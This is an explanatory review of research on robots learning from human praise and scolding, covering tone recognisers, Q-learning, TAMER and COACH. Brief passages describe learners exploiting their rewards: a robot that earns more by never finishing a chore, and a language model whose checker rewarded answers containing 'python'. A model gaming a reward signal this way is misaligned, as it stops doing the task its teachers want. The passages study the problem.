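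The two collections differ in their speakers as well as in how exaggerated the speech is. BabyEars has four times as many speakers as the Kismet collection, and half of them are men. When Shami and Verhelst trained a classifier on one collection and tested it on the other, using only the three classes they share, it did little better than always choosing the most common class. A robot trained on Kismet's caregivers would probably have trouble in an ordinary family. Training on both collections gave much more promising results, so the problem may be the narrow range of voices rather than the method.

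Breazeal and Aryananda say that their recogniser is specific to women, particularly those who use motherese effectively. They suggest training a separate model for men or making the existing one more neutral. The classifier uses low mean pitch as a sign of prohibition, and the graph of its training data gives that pitch in hertz rather than relative to each speaker's average. A man's praise might be as low as a woman's scolding, so the classifier could mistake it for prohibition. Such a reversal, which did not occur with the women's voices, would be worse than a general loss of accuracy. Speaker normalisation might reduce the problem, but Breazeal and Aryananda did not test it.

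### The robot's face as a check

A recogniser's mistakes cause less trouble if the speaker can see them. Breazeal and Aryananda therefore connected the recogniser to the programs that controlled Kismet's expression. Each recognised intention changed three numbers: arousal, valence and stance, which is the robot's tendency to approach or withdraw. Approval raised valence and made the robot smile and lean forward. Prohibition lowered arousal and valence, so the robot dipped its head, drooped its ears and frowned. A call for attention raised arousal, and soothing lowered it.

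Six processes with names such as joy, anger and sorrow competed on the basis of these numbers, and the winner controlled the robot. Changing the face had a lower threshold than changing behaviour, so the speaker saw an expression before the robot acted. An active process took time to fade, so one prohibition after several approvals wouldn't immediately turn the smile into a frown. This reduces the effect of an isolated recognition error, but the first real scolding after a run of praise may also have no visible effect.

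Speakers can check whether Kismet has understood them only if they can read its face. Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, showed photographs of Kismet to 17 people, mostly 12-year-olds, who chose from ten labels. About four in five recognised joy, and about as many recognised sorrow. In a smaller test with seven people and video clips, 86% recognised sorrow but only 57% recognised joy, and those who got joy wrong often chose interest. Kismet shows interest in response to a call for attention, so a speaker could fail to notice when the recogniser mistook praise for a call for attention, which was its most common error on praise.

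The women in the experiment constantly used Kismet's face as feedback. They repeated their message with small variations until its expression changed, and often exaggerated their tone strongly if the expression was wrong. *Regulation and Entrainment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Breazeal, 2002) includes a log of one such correction. A woman asked, "Who's the pretty robot?" and Kismet lowered its head and looked sad. She sat back and softly said, "Oh no." Then she leaned far forward and said, "You're great" in a high, excited voice, and the robot raised its head and smiled.

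The robot's face had reacted to praise as if it were a scolding, although the table for the new speakers contains no such reversal. The opposite also happened in Breazeal and Aryananda's experiment, when Kismet smiled while one woman was scolding it. She giggled, said that volume would help, and tried again more loudly. The logs don't show how the recogniser had classified the speech in these cases. It may have classified it correctly while an earlier emotional state still controlled the face, or the utterances may have been among those left out of the table. Either way, a low reversal rate in the recogniser does not guarantee a low rate in the whole robot.

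### What correction does to the teaching signal

The robot is more likely to classify a message correctly in the end if the speaker repeats and exaggerates it, but the repetition could cause problems for a learning algorithm. In the published log of one new speaker, most attempts at scolding took four to six utterances. If the algorithm subtracted a point for each scolding utterance it recognised, the punishment would depend on how long she had to keep trying. The later utterances might also penalise whatever the robot did after the first, such as lowering its head.

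Exaggeration causes a similar difficulty with intensity. When Kismet only dipped its head, one woman went on scolding it in a lower and lower voice until it frowned. Her voice became more forceful because the robot hadn't responded enough, not because its offence had got worse. A learner that used vocal intensity to measure disapproval would have to allow for this.

Delays make it harder still to match the voice to an action. Kismet's classifier produced a result about 0.5 seconds after the speaker stopped, and the robot took another one to two seconds to respond. Speakers usually said one to three more short phrases in that time and didn't seem bothered. But a robot that begins a new action every half second would have begun three to five more by the time its face changed. A learner could avoid most of this delay by using the classifier's result directly and assigning it to the time when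 the speaker began.

Kismet's face also affected the people teaching it. Several women said they felt "terrible" or "guilty" when Kismet looked sad after a scolding, and often stopped and turned to the experimenter with an anguished expression. One caregiver apologised to the robot and explained that it was just an experiment. Some speakers lowered their heads as Kismet lowered its own, and both looked more and more dejected.

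Kismet's sad face helps speakers confirm that a scolding was recognised, but the guilt it causes might make their next scolding less clear. None of the studies measured whether guilt changed how people taught. If it makes them scold more gently, the recogniser will miss more of their scoldings, since it detected only a third of the medium-strength ones. Comforting the robot straight away could also weaken the lesson, because Kismet's emotion system treated comfort as moderately positive.

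These are problems for a robot that learns, but *Recognition of Affective Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* states that Kismet "does not learn from humans yet". Praise changed its emotional state and expression for a while, but did not make it more likely to repeat what it had been doing. The women praised and scolded Kismet because the experimenters had asked them to, not because of anything it had done, so the recordings can't show whether people would use the same tones to judge a robot's actions.

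## Nico: learning a wave from a tutor's tone

Five years after Breazeal and Aryananda's study of Kismet, Kim and Scassellati (2007) connected a tone recogniser to a learning algorithm in *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*. Their humanoid robot, Nico, waved by moving its elbow back and forth, and a human tutor responded aloud. Software classified the tone of each response as approval or disapproval, and Nico used these classifications to find the wave the tutor wanted.

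### From sound to reward

The program first had to find speech in background noise. Kim and Scassellati used a maximum-likelihood detector, which has one statistical model of speech and another of noise. For each short stretch of sound, it picks the model that makes the measurements more likely. Kismet's classifier chose between its classes in the same way.

The program then described each utterance by 15 prosodic features and classified it with a method called k-nearest neighbours. This method stores examples of the tutor's approval and disapproval, each with its label. With 15 features, each example is a point in a 15-dimensional space, and the distance between two utterances x and y is

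distance = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₁₅ − y₁₅)²]

Kim and Scassellati set k to 3, so the program found the three stored examples closest to the new utterance and gave it the label that most of them had. A tie was impossible because there were only two labels.

The vote protects against a single odd example. If each of the three neighbours had an independent 75% chance of carrying the right label, the majority would be right 84% of the time. Real neighbours are not independent, because an utterance that sounds like one scolding probably sounds like several.

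Knierim and colleagues describe the system differently, with three features measured over 25-millisecond snippets: the total energy, the variance of the log-magnitude spectrum and the variance of the log-spectral energy. These probably belong to the speech detector, which Kim and Scassellati describe separately from the 15-feature classifier. None of the three is pitch, and a voice at 120 hertz vibrates only three times in 25 milliseconds, which is far too short for its pitch to rise and fall. The features would be more useful for telling a voice from the hum of a fan. If Nico had judged approval from them alone, it would have learned from how loud and how bright the tutor sounded, and hardly at all from intonation.

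The classifier labeled all speech as approval or disapproval, with no neutral label like Kismet's, so every error on real feedback turned one into the other. A cough that the detector mistook for speech would also have become a reward or a punishment.

Both the detector and the classifier learned from the tutor's own voice, which avoids the problem that a man's praise can be as low in pitch as a woman's scolding. But Austermann and Yamada report in *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks* that people give feedback differently when interacting with a robot than when recording it in advance, so they collected theirs during games. A tutor who records her examples before the lesson may likewise sound different after watching the robot wave many times.

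### Learning which wave to make

Each wave had an amplitude, which was how far the elbow moved, and a frequency, which was how many times per second it moved back and forth. Nico could choose from nine waves, as three amplitudes and three frequencies would give. The robot made a wave, received the tutor's feedback, updated its estimates with Q-learning and tried again.

In the simplest version of this task, each wave is an action and has no effect on what happens next. The term for future reward then drops out of the Q-learning rule:

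Q(wave) ← (1 − α) Q(wave) + α r

The reward r is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. If a wave's entry starts at 0 and α is 0.1, three approvals raise it to 0.271 and one disapproval then lowers it to about 0.144. Over many trials the entry settles around the wave's average reward, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if the tutor approves of the wave 90% of the time.

The robot also has to keep trying waves that don't currently look best. Suppose the recogniser mistakes the tutor's first "lovely!" for disapproval, so the entry for her favourite wave drops to −0.1. A robot that always picked the highest entry might find another wave she quite liked and never return to her favourite.

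Alternating waves and feedback makes credit assignment easy, since each response refers to the wave the robot has just made. But people don't naturally take turns this way. *How people talk when teaching a robot*, by Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which people teaching a robotic dinosaur spoke before it had finished its action.

### Errors that slow learning down

How accurate does the recogniser have to be? Suppose it classifies both approval and disapproval correctly with probability p. When the tutor approves, the learner receives +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, which averages

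p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

When the tutor disapproves, the average reward is −(2p − 1), where p is the recognition accuracy. Recognition errors therefore multiply every wave's average reward by 2p − 1, which is 0.68 at 84% accuracy.

The examples that follow are illustrations, not measurements of Nico. Suppose the tutor approves of wave A 90% of the time and wave B 60% of the time, with approval scored as +1 and disapproval as −1. If the robot recognizes every tone correctly, the waves average 0.8 and 0.2. At 84% accuracy, they average 0.544 and 0.136. Wave A still leads, but the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.408 and is easier to miss by chance.

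The number of trials needed depends on the standard error, which is how much a measured average typically differs from the true one. Each reward is +1 or −1, so its variance is 1 minus the square of its average. If the robot tries each wave n times, the standard error of the gap between averages m_A and m_B is

√[(2 − m_A² − m_B²) / n]

For the gap to be twice its standard error, n has to be

n = 4 (2 − m_A² − m_B²) / (m_A − m_B)²

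At that point, wave A will be ahead in about 98% of lessons. With perfect recognition, this takes 4 × 1.32 / 0.36, or about 15 trials of each wave. With 84% accuracy, it takes 4 × 1.686 / 0.1665, or about 41. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Recognition accuracy | Average for wave A | Average for wave B | Trials of each wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 15 |
| 95% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 20 |
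| 84% | 0.54 | 0.14 | 41 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 82 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 548 |

If the robot tried all nine waves equally often and each trial took ten seconds, 15 trials per wave would take about 23 minutes and 41 would take about an hour. The robot could save some of that time by dropping waves the tutor clearly dislikes. Few tutors would have the patience for the training needed at 60% accuracy.

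The learning rate, α, also limits how much the robot can benefit from extra trials. With a fixed α, recent rewards count for more than old ones, and each entry eventually fluctuates as much as a simple average of the rewards from (2 − α)/α trials. For α = 0.1 that is 19 trials, however long the lesson lasts. To match an average over 41 trials, α would have to be about 0.048.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) proves a more general result for a version of Q-learning. In it, e₊ is the probability that the learner receives the low reward when the high one was correct, and e₋ is the probability of the opposite error. The number of samples sufficient to learn a good policy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)². At 84% accuracy, both error rates are 0.16, so this number is about 2.2 times what it is with perfect recognition. Choosing between waves A and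 B takes 2.8 times as many samples because the tutor approves of wave A almost every time, which makes the choice unusually quick when recognition is perfect.

The two error rates may differ, since a recogniser may be better at detecting scolding than praise, as Kismet's was. Unequal error rates shift the average rewards of all the waves and shrink the gaps between them, but they don't change the waves' order as long as e₊ + e₋ is below 1 and the rates are the same for every wave. If the sum is exactly 1, the rewards contain no information, and if it is above 1, the order reverses. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for language models that learn from an unreliable grader.

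Experiments with language models broadly support the idea that random errors slow learning without ruining it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such errors, describes a study in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions used to train the model Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the factor of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. The factor describes the average signal, and a particular learner may be less stable than the average suggests. Language models also train on far more responses than a person could praise or scold in an afternoon.

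### Errors that teach the wrong wave

The order of the waves can be trusted only if the recogniser is equally reliable after each of them. The noise of a moving robot's motors is a good reason to doubt this. Nishimura, Nakano and colleagues (2006) point out that the motors are closer to a robot's microphones than the speaker is, so the noise can be louder than the speech. They also note that a given gesture produces almost the same noise every time. *On the Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition for Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 study with the humanoid robot iCub, lists joint movements and fans among the noises that make it harder to recognise emotion in speech.

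Imagine, again as an illustration, that the tutor likes a wide, fast wave best and approves of it 80% of the time. She approves of a small, slow one 65% of the time. She talks while the arm is moving, and the motor noise makes the recogniser misclassify 35% of her responses to the wide wave but only 5% of her responses to the small one. The average rewards are then

wide wave: (0.80 − 0.20) × (1 − 2 × 0.35) = 0.18

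small wave: (0.65 − 0.35) × (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.27

The robot learns to prefer the small wave, which the tutor likes less, once the recogniser's error rate for the wide wave exceeds 27.5%. Even then, the recogniser is still well above chance on both waves.

Longer practice makes this worse. The robot would favour the wrong wave about 60% of the time after 15 trials of each, and about 98% of the time after about 940 trials of each.

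Wang and colleagues correct for known error rates by replacing each observed reward with one that averages out to the true value. When both kinds of error are equally common, this means dividing the reward by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. If the robot knew the rate for each wave, it could divide 0.18 by 0.3 and 0.27 by 0.9 and recover the true averages of 0.6 and 0.3. But the basic method assumes the same error rates in every situation. If the robot used the overall rate of 20% for both waves, it would get 0.30 and 0.45, which still puts the waves in the wrong order.

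The separate rates would also be hard to work out from the lesson itself. In this example, the robot receives "approval" after 59% of the wide waves. The tutor might approve 80% of the time with a recogniser that often fails, or 59% of the time with a perfect recogniser. Wang and colleagues estimate error rates from repeated observations, but only where the true reward for an action is always the same. A tutor who sometimes changes her mind breaks that condition, so someone would have to label a sample of her responses to each wave.

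A simpler remedy is to keep the noise out of the recording. The robot could hold its arm still before it listens, if the tutor is willing to wait, or the tutor could wear a microphone, as Kismet's caregivers did. Nishimura and colleagues instead proposed estimating the noise from the robot's own movements, which is possible because the noise is so repeatable.

Motor noise could do even more harm if the detector mistook it for speech. A noisy wave might then register as approval when the tutor had not responded, and the robot would learn to repeat that wave. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the most damaging errors in language-model training are false approvals that the learner can trigger. In one experiment they describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the share of arithmetic problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

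### One tutor and a fixed goal

Kim and Scassellati report that Nico learned the wave its tutor wanted. This is evidence that a robot can learn from the tone of one familiar voice, at least when it has only a few behaviours to choose from. The result doesn't show that the recogniser was very accurate, because with enough trials a mediocre one would also have found the right wave. Their abstract gives neither the number of trials nor the recogniser's accuracy. The number of separate lessons also matters, because a robot that picked a wave at random would be right one time in nine. A single success could therefore be luck, but three in a row would happen by luck only once in 729 attempts.

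Tone may also have been only part of the signal. The classifier had no transcript, but words affect measurements such as duration and the pattern of loudness. If a tutor always says "very good" for approval and "no" for disapproval, a classifier trained on her voice could separate the two phrases by their length and rhythm even if she spoke both in a flat voice. A stricter test would have the tutor use the same words for approval and disapproval.

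Other tutors' tone could be harder to recognise. In an earlier study, *Prosody recognition in male infant-directed speech*, Robinson-Mosher and Scassellati (2004) asked men and women to imitate the way adults talk to infants, and sorted the recordings into the same five classes as Kismet's recogniser. Their nearest-neighbour classifier was right on 62.5% of the men's utterances and 66.7% of the women's. Men's voices are therefore usable, which the Kismet experiments had left open. The scores are a poor guide to Nico's accuracy, because Nico had the easier task of choosing between two classes in one familiar voice.

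Longer tasks would need far more feedback. If Nico could also move its shoulder in nine ways, it would have 81 combinations, and trying each one 41 times would take 3,321 trials. A learner could reduce this number by assuming that similar waves earn similar rewards, instead of storing a separate value for each wave in a lookup table. Nico also gets feedback right after each wave. In a task such as clearing a table, an early mistake may become obvious only several steps later, so the robot would have to learn from feedback that is both late and sometimes wrong.

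The tutor in these calculations also wants the same wave throughout. Kim and colleagues found that people's vocal feedback changes with the learner's past performance, so the average reward for a wave may drift during a lesson. A higher learning rate lets the robot follow such changes faster, but it averages out fewer recognition errors. An entry moves halfway to its new average after about seven trials of that wave with α at 0.1, and after about 14 with α at 0.048, the value that matches an average of 41 trials.

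## Pleo: what people say, and when, while teaching a robot

Nico's tutor responded after Nico finished waving. Two years later, Kim and colleagues observed how people teach when the lesson is less structured. In unscripted one-to-one sessions, participants talked to Pleo, a robotic dinosaur, while it chose toy buildings and knocked them down.

The participants used intensely emotional tones of voice without being asked to, unlike the women who spoke to Kismet. The robot may still have encouraged these tones, since people might talk to a toy dinosaur as affectionately as they would to Kismet, with its infant-like face.

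People also spoke before Pleo had finished an action, and what they said depended on how well it had done so far. Kim and colleagues point out that this contradicts the usual assumption in reinforcement learning that the reward function is stationary and path-independent, meaning that it stays fixed for the whole lesson and doesn't depend on how the robot reached its current state. A teacher who laughs at a robot's first mistake and groans when it makes the same mistake a third time breaks both assumptions.

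### Direction, guidance and feedback

Kim and colleagues divide a teacher's speech into three phases: direction before the robot acts, guidance while it shows what it intends to do, and feedback after it has finished. If Pleo is facing a red tower and a blue one, and the teacher wants it to knock down the red one, "The red one, Pleo!" is direction. "Yes, that's it", said as the robot turns towards the red tower, is guidance, and "Good boy!", said after the tower has fallen, is feedback.

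She might say all of these warmly, and a tone recogniser could label each of them as approval, but only "Good boy!" judges a completed action. Suppose she says "Yes, that's it" because the robot intends the right action, then groans when it swerves into the blue tower. A learner that adds up the rewards for the whole episode gets +1 for the encouragement and −1 for the groan, so it receives no net penalty for the mistake. If the recogniser doesn't detect the groan, the total is +1, and the robot becomes more likely to hit the blue tower next time.

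A robot can track when its own actions begin and end, so it could use timing to sort some of this speech. It could treat anything said while it approaches a tower as guidance to continue or stop. Feedback and direction are harder to separate this way. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* gives the typical delay of human feedback as 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A "no" that begins half a second after one action ends could therefore be a judgement on that action or a warning about the next.

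### A simulated kitchen without speech

People try to guide a learner even when they can't talk to it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people used a computer mouse to train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and Sophie learned through Q-learning.

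Participants dragged the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and +1. Clicking on an object first was supposed to make the reward about that object, but the learner treated these rewards like any others so that Thomaz and colleagues could study what people were trying to communicate.

The experimenters told participants that they could send Sophie only feedback, not instructions, but many tried to instruct her anyway. The clearest sign was that 15 of the 18 participants gave a positive reward to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. She had not done anything useful with the object yet, so Thomaz and colleagues interpret this as a suggestion to use it next. If Sophie had just put the eggs back on the shelf, praise that meant "now take the bowl" made her more likely to repeat that action.

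The interface may have raised this number, since letting people click on a bowl encourages them to point at it. Many participants gave up on object rewards once they noticed these had no special effect. The participants were also more familiar with machine learning than most people, rating their experience at 3.7 out of 7 on average.

Thomaz and colleagues planned to give guidance its own mouse button in the next version, and Sophie would respond by looking for an action that involved the indicated object. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) report that adding guidance significantly improved several measures of learning in a second user study. A robot taught by voice would have to recognise guidance from the timing, words or tone of the speech, because it would have no separate button for it.

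### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of the rewards participants gave Sophie were positive. Her improvement doesn't fully explain this, because most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before she behaved correctly.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons. People may have wanted to motivate Sophie, and several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have stopped punishing her because it seemed to have no effect, since a Q-learner doesn't visibly react to a −1. Kismet's drooping ears gave speakers such a reaction. Thomaz and colleagues proposed that Sophie "undo" her last action after negative feedback whenever she could.

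The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as it went on. Participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping.

Surplus praise can make a learner prolong its task, because Q-learning adds up all the reward to come. Say an owner gives +1 when a robot finishes a chore and an encouraging word worth +0.3 after every step before that. With a discount factor of 0.75, the value used for Sophie, the robot can earn

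finishing now: 1

never finishing: 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.75² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.75) = 1.2

It does better by never finishing.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people give enough surplus praise to cause this. They asked 39 people online to train 24 virtual dogs to reach a house by a path that ran beside a garden. Each dog took a single step, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The trials covered every possible step, so the researchers could add up the feedback a dog would receive on any route.

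One six-step route followed the path towards the house, then returned through the garden to the start. It earned +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. A dog that cared enough about future praise would keep walking this loop and never go into the house.

Most participants thought that dogs cared about praise, and 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. But they seem to have meant their feedback as a comment on each step rather than as a reward for the dog to accumulate. Seventeen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 tended to reward any step on the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could get praise by pacing back and forth. Only one participant gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising dog.

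In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. Ho and colleagues had scripted its behaviour so that it walked perfectly on days 6 and 7 and took the loop on day 8. Participants gave smaller rewards for correct steps after day 3, as the dog improved, but these rewards stayed positive. They still gave the loop +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

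### TAMER: predicting what the teacher will approve of

If people use feedback to comment on actions, a learner can treat it that way. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) proposed TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER agent learns to predict the human reward for each action in each state, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up later rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the teacher has already considered the consequences. In the chore example, it would predict +1 for finishing and +0.3 for another step, so it would finish.

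This removes most of the credit assignment problem, since feedback refers to something recent. The remaining difficulty is the teacher's reaction time, which TAMER accounts for in fast tasks by spreading each reward over recent actions. Each action's share, called its credit, is the probability that the teacher was responding to it.

In one of Knox and Stone's tests, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, a window of 0.4 seconds. Suppose a reward arrives just as a step ends. The latest step began 0.15 seconds ago, too recently to have caused the reward, so it gets no credit. The step before it lasted from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago. It overlaps the window for 0.1 seconds and gets 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 of the credit. The two earlier steps lie entirely within the window and get 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375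 each.

The agent then compares the reward with its prediction, averaged using the same credits. If it had predicted 0.4 for each of the four actions and the teacher gives +1, the error is 0.6. With a step size of 0.2 and a separate entry for each action, every prediction moves by 0.2 × 0.6 × its credit:

| Time before the reward | Credit | Old prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
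| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.430 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.445 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.445 |

If the teacher does nothing, TAMER changes nothing, because she may have stopped paying attention or be satisfied already.

Knox and Stone tested this by having people press one key for positive feedback and another for negative. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, after two practice runs each. Their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, while one of the better earlier methods cleared about five at that stage and took around 120 games to reach 50. Programs that could practise for thousands of games eventually did far better, and one cleared more than 586,000 lines. Another 19 people trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley, the task with the 150-millisecond steps. Their agents did better than a well-tuned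 conventional learner for the first five attempts and about as well afterwards.

A robot that listens to speech would need a different delay window. Suppose a teacher takes 0.4 seconds to react to a mistake and scolds for one second, and the recogniser takes another 0.5 seconds, as Kismet's did. The robot then gets the result 1.9 seconds after the mistake. With a window of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, it would link the scolding to actions that began after the teacher started speaking, unless it counted back from the start of her speech.

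Speech before an action is a harder problem because TAMER assigns credit only to past actions. A warm "The red one, Pleo!" would reward whatever the robot had just been doing. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal mention preliminary work on a version that accepts feedback on intended actions. They planned to have their robot, Nexi, express its intentions so that a teacher could punish a harmful action before it happened. This would let the robot learn from what Kim and colleagues call guidance.

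Timing also caused trouble in the main study of Nexi, a wheeled robot that learned five behaviours, such as keeping a conversational distance from an object. Nexi took a moment to visibly move after changing its action, so some rewards went to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to give the trainer time to respond to what he saw. Active training then took between 4.7 and 27.3 minutes per behaviour. Knox himself trained the robot, using a remote control, so the study doesn't show how well a newcomer would do.

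### COACH: praise measured against expectations

TAMER can cope with surplus praise, but fading praise can make it unlearn a correct choice. For example, enthusiastic early praise might leave a robot with a prediction of 0.8 for putting a cup on the shelf, and 0.5 for the table, an acceptable second choice. If the owner then takes the shelf for granted and her praise cools to +0.2, seven more correct choices at a learning rate of 0.1 lower the shelf prediction to 0.487, and the robot switches to the table even though she praised it every time it chose the shelf.

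*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* demonstrates this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The trainer used TAMER and many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward, and it drove forward, because one reward was so much weaker than the earlier burst that it lowered the predicted reward for staying still.

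The same paper tested whether people's feedback depends on what they expect of the learner. Participants trained a virtual dog they believed was bad, alright or good at walking to a goal, and saw it behave that way twice. On the third walk, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to +50, feedback on its first step averaged +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good. People therefore rewarded or punished the same step depending on the dog's history, as Kim and colleagues found with speech to Pleo.

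The learning method proposed in the paper is COACH, or "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, or how much better or worse an action is than expected. COACH doesn't store a prediction of the reward at all. It adjusts the settings θ that determine the policy π:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

The teacher's feedback is f, and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇π(s,a) is the direction to move the settings to make action a more likely in state s. Dividing by π(s,a), the current probability of the action, gives rarely chosen actions larger updates, which makes up for how seldom the robot tries them. Positive feedback, however faint, always strengthens the action. If the owner's praise for the shelf drops from +0.8 to +0.2, the robot learns more slowly but still in the right direction.

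Advantage feedback also averages to zero over the learner's own choices. The robot from the first example of fading praise chose the shelf nine times in ten, with an advantage of +0.04, and the sink once in ten, with −0.36. The average is 0.9 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.36 = 0. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this to prove that a variant of COACH converges when the feedback equals the advantage. Any feedback on later actions that is credited to an earlier one cancels out on average.

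But people's feedback matches the advantage only loosely. Once a dog walks perfectly, a correct step has zero advantage and a wrong step has a negative one, so the total feedback for Ho and colleagues' loop should have been negative on day 8, but it was +0.67. In the training experiment with the three kinds of dog, a dog that had been alright and stayed alright should have received about zero, but participants gave it the most negative average. Its difference from the good dog wasn't statistically significant, however. The experiment is stronger evidence that feedback changes sign with the learner's skill than it is for any exact formula.

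On the TurtleBot, COACH chose an action every 33 milliseconds and learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler behaviours, such as going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer was a co-author who deliberately reduced his praise as the robot improved, the strategy COACH is designed for. A more effusive trainer might have produced a different result.

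That trainer gave +1, −1 or +4 with a game controller, and +4 also credited actions from further back. COACH keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace. For +1 and −1 the record faded by 5% at each step, so an action's share of the feedback halved in just under half a second. For +4 it faded by 0.01% at each step, so the share took nearly four minutes to halve. This let the trainer approve of either a single movement or a whole performance. A speaker might make the same distinction by tone, with a quick "good" for a movement and a delighted "well done!" for a performance, but a recogniser that reports only approval or disapproval would lose it.

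*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER to high-dimensional states such as images, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did the same for COACH.

### Learning how a teacher gives feedback

Teachers also differ in when they stay silent. One may praise 80% of correct actions and never comment on wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand and this teacher says nothing, the probability that it was wrong is 1 / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.83. If the teacher instead scolds 80% of wrong actions and never comments on correct ones, silence means the action was right with the same probability.

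Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat a trainer's feedback, or lack of it, as communication whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy. Their SABL algorithm has parameters for how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment, and it can learn these parameters, so a programmer doesn't have to guess them.

Recognition errors do more harm when the learner interprets silence. A learner that ignores silence learns nothing from a scolding the recogniser misses, but one that has learned that its teacher is quiet when satisfied will take the missed scolding as approval. If the recogniser misses 40% of this teacher's scoldings, the learner perceives silence after 52% of wrong actions instead of 20%. The probability that an action followed by silence was right is then only 1 / (1 + 0.52), or 0.66, and a learner that still assumes 0.83 will be overconfident.

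A learner could also estimate how reliable a teacher is. The Advise method needs the probability C that she judges correctly, and her consistency gives some indication of it. If she judges the same action twice and her errors are independent, her two verdicts agree with probability

C² + (1 − C)²

Agreement in 68% of cases would correspond to a C of 0.8, assuming that she is right more often than wrong. But she may be consistently wrong, which this calculation can't detect, or her standards may have risen. A teacher might praise the robot for an indirect route on Monday because it used to trample the garden, then scold it for the same route on Friday because she now expects better. Both verdicts are sensible, but the learner would treat the disagreement as carelessness and give less weight to everything she says.

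Comparing only verdicts given within a few minutes of each other would reduce this error, since the robot's skill would have changed little in that time. But it would also leave far fewer pairs to compare, and a robot that has just been scolded may not repeat the action soon enough to form a pair.

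## AIBO: learning how one user approves and disapproves

Researchers trained Kismet's recogniser on the voices of two caregivers and Nico's on the voice of its tutor, and they collected and labelled the examples. A household robot has to get labelled examples from its owner. It could ask her to say a few words of praise and a few of disapproval, but she might express them differently when she is reacting to something the robot has done.

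*Learning to Understand Multimodal Commands and Feedback for Human-Robot Interaction* (Austermann, 2010) describes a small Wizard-of-Oz study in which four male graduate students told the robot dog AIBO to push coloured bricks onto sheets of paper, while a hidden operator deliberately caused it to make mistakes. For part of the session, each man chose and recorded his praise and scolding in advance and was told to use nothing else. Only 23 of the 48 reactions followed the recording. In 18 the participant added something, and in seven he did something different.

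The restriction also made them react less often. They responded to 86% of the robot's mistakes when they had to use the recorded feedback, and to 96% when they could react as they liked. For good actions, the figures were 38% and 48%. Four people are too few for a statistical test, but the study suggests that a robot calibrated with feedback given on request will hear many reactions it has no example of. It compared what people said and did, not how their voices sounded, so it doesn't show whether they say the same word in a different tone.

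### Games with a known answer

Austermann and Yamada had the robot provoke real reactions instead. In one game, AIBO had to look at a row of six pictures and choose the one that matched a sample. The program running the game had the answer, so the robot could choose a right or wrong picture on purpose. It could then label the person's reaction as approval after a right choice and disapproval after a wrong one, so nobody had to transcribe or label anything by hand.

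The participants thought they were teaching AIBO the game, and its mistakes were reduced over time to keep up that impression. Austermann worried that people who knew the robot was actually learning how they gave feedback would speak slowly or repeat the same sentences to help it.

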